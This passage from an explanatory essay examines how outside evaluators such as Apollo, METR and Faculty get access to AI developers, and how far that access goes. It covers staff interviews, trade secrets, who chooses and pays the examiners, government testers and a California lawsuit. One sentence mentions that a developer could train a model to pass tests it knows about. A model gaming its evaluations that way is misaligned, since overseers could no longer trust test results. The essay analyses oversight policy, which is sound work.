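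Conversations with staff are the most sensitive part. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's employees use to talk to each other.

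Employees may be wary of talking to outside assessors even when they are allowed to. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them say they believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved in the Hugging Face report. Whoever is right, colleagues who saw the dismissals have a reason to say less to an assessor. In McCubbins and Schwartz's theory, oversight relies on people who raise the alarm, and inside a company those people are its employees.

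OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Some caution in a first trial is reasonable, but Altman had promised employee-like access without mentioning a more limited trial. By the criteria of Brundage and colleagues, Apollo's four months and access to training records resemble a level 2 audit, but the narrow questions and restricted interviews mean that Apollo will establish much less about the company as a whole.

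### Trade secrets and security

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues accept that an evaluator could use the probabilities behind a model's answers to work out its size and design, which a competitor would like to know. A version of the model that doesn't refuse requests could help someone carry out a cyberattack. An evaluator who moves from one developer to another may unintentionally carry valuable knowledge with them. Supervising visitors takes up the time of engineers who understand the systems.

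Companies in other industries manage similar risks during a merger by letting a small "clean team" read confidential files in an isolated room. Developers could likewise give evaluators company computers, log every file they open and sue anyone who leaks. These measures protect secrets without hiding anything from the evaluators. However, some technical tools for secure access have so far worked only on small systems.

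Other precautions weaken the examination. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators discussed having employees observe embedded teams. Brundage and colleagues instead want a test environment that the developer cannot watch, because a developer that knows the tests can train its model to pass them. Employees are also less likely to mention a problem in front of a colleague. Another idea under discussion would stop evaluators from working inside two developers at once. This would protect secrets but make companies harder to compare, and there are few qualified evaluators.

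The hardest disputes concern facts that are both commercially valuable and relevant to safety. How a developer trained a model may be its most closely guarded secret and may also explain why the model misbehaved. A reasonable compromise is to let the examiner read everything and publish the conclusion without describing the training method. Brundage and colleagues suggest sending the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator.

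Apollo's agreement with OpenAI partly achieves this. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the deletions affect what readers can judge. Nobody knows yet how they would settle a disagreement about whether an embarrassing passage is also a trade secret.

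According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible or would endanger security or intellectual property. Brundage and colleagues sensibly propose that an auditor who is denied information without adequate justification should assume the worst and report accordingly, as financial auditors do, so that developers have something to lose by refusing.

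### Choosing, paying and forcing change

| Examination | Who chose and paid the examiner | How complete the records are | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 audit, as proposed | Probably the developer, under rules against shopping for a lenient auditor | Samples from several parts of the company | The auditor reports, though the public may get a redacted version |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI invited them, and they took no fee | Most of the agents' activity on the board, within the agreed dates | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
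| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic chose and pays it | Similar to an employee's access, with details unsettled in October | Unsettled in October |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI chose it | Selected models, data and staff | Apollo, subject to redactions and OpenAI's confirmation of what staff said |

Under every arrangement in the table, the developer largely chooses its own examiner. The Gujarat experiment gives reason to worry about this, since pollution auditors became far more honest once factories could no longer choose or pay them. Brundage and colleagues recognise the danger, citing Enron, the energy company whose auditors missed its fraud. They would require outside funding at level 3. Below that, they rely on disclosure, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and auditors having a variety of clients. Auditors will find it hard to vary their clients in an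 industry with only a handful of leading developers.

METR avoids part of this conflict by refusing payment, though free computing is also worth a great deal, and most evaluators cannot afford to work unpaid indefinitely. Interests can also overlap through acquisitions. According to a press report that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Paying examiners from a public fund or an industry levy, and having someone other than the developer assign them, would be closer to what worked in Gujarat.

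Government testers do not depend on developers for their income. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety problems these institutes found. These fixes show that private scrutiny can change a product without publication or a penalty, at least when the developer agrees there is a problem. Both institutes are public bodies, so people can request their records, subject to the usual exemptions for confidential commercial information.

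None of these examiners can order a developer to do anything when it disagrees with them. The board that reviewed the Kennedy assassination files could order their release, but METR can only publish what OpenAI lets it publish and hope that somebody acts. Brundage and colleagues want governments and insurers to demand audits, so that a developer with a bad result would lose contracts or insurance. They also propose a body to supervise the auditors and withdraw accreditation from careless auditors.

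Unlike evaluators, a court can compel a company to produce records. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and Bonta pointed to the Hugging Face incident as evidence of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. If the case proceeds, the state's lawyers can use discovery to question managers under oath and to seek records that were outside METR's agreement, including those about OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident.
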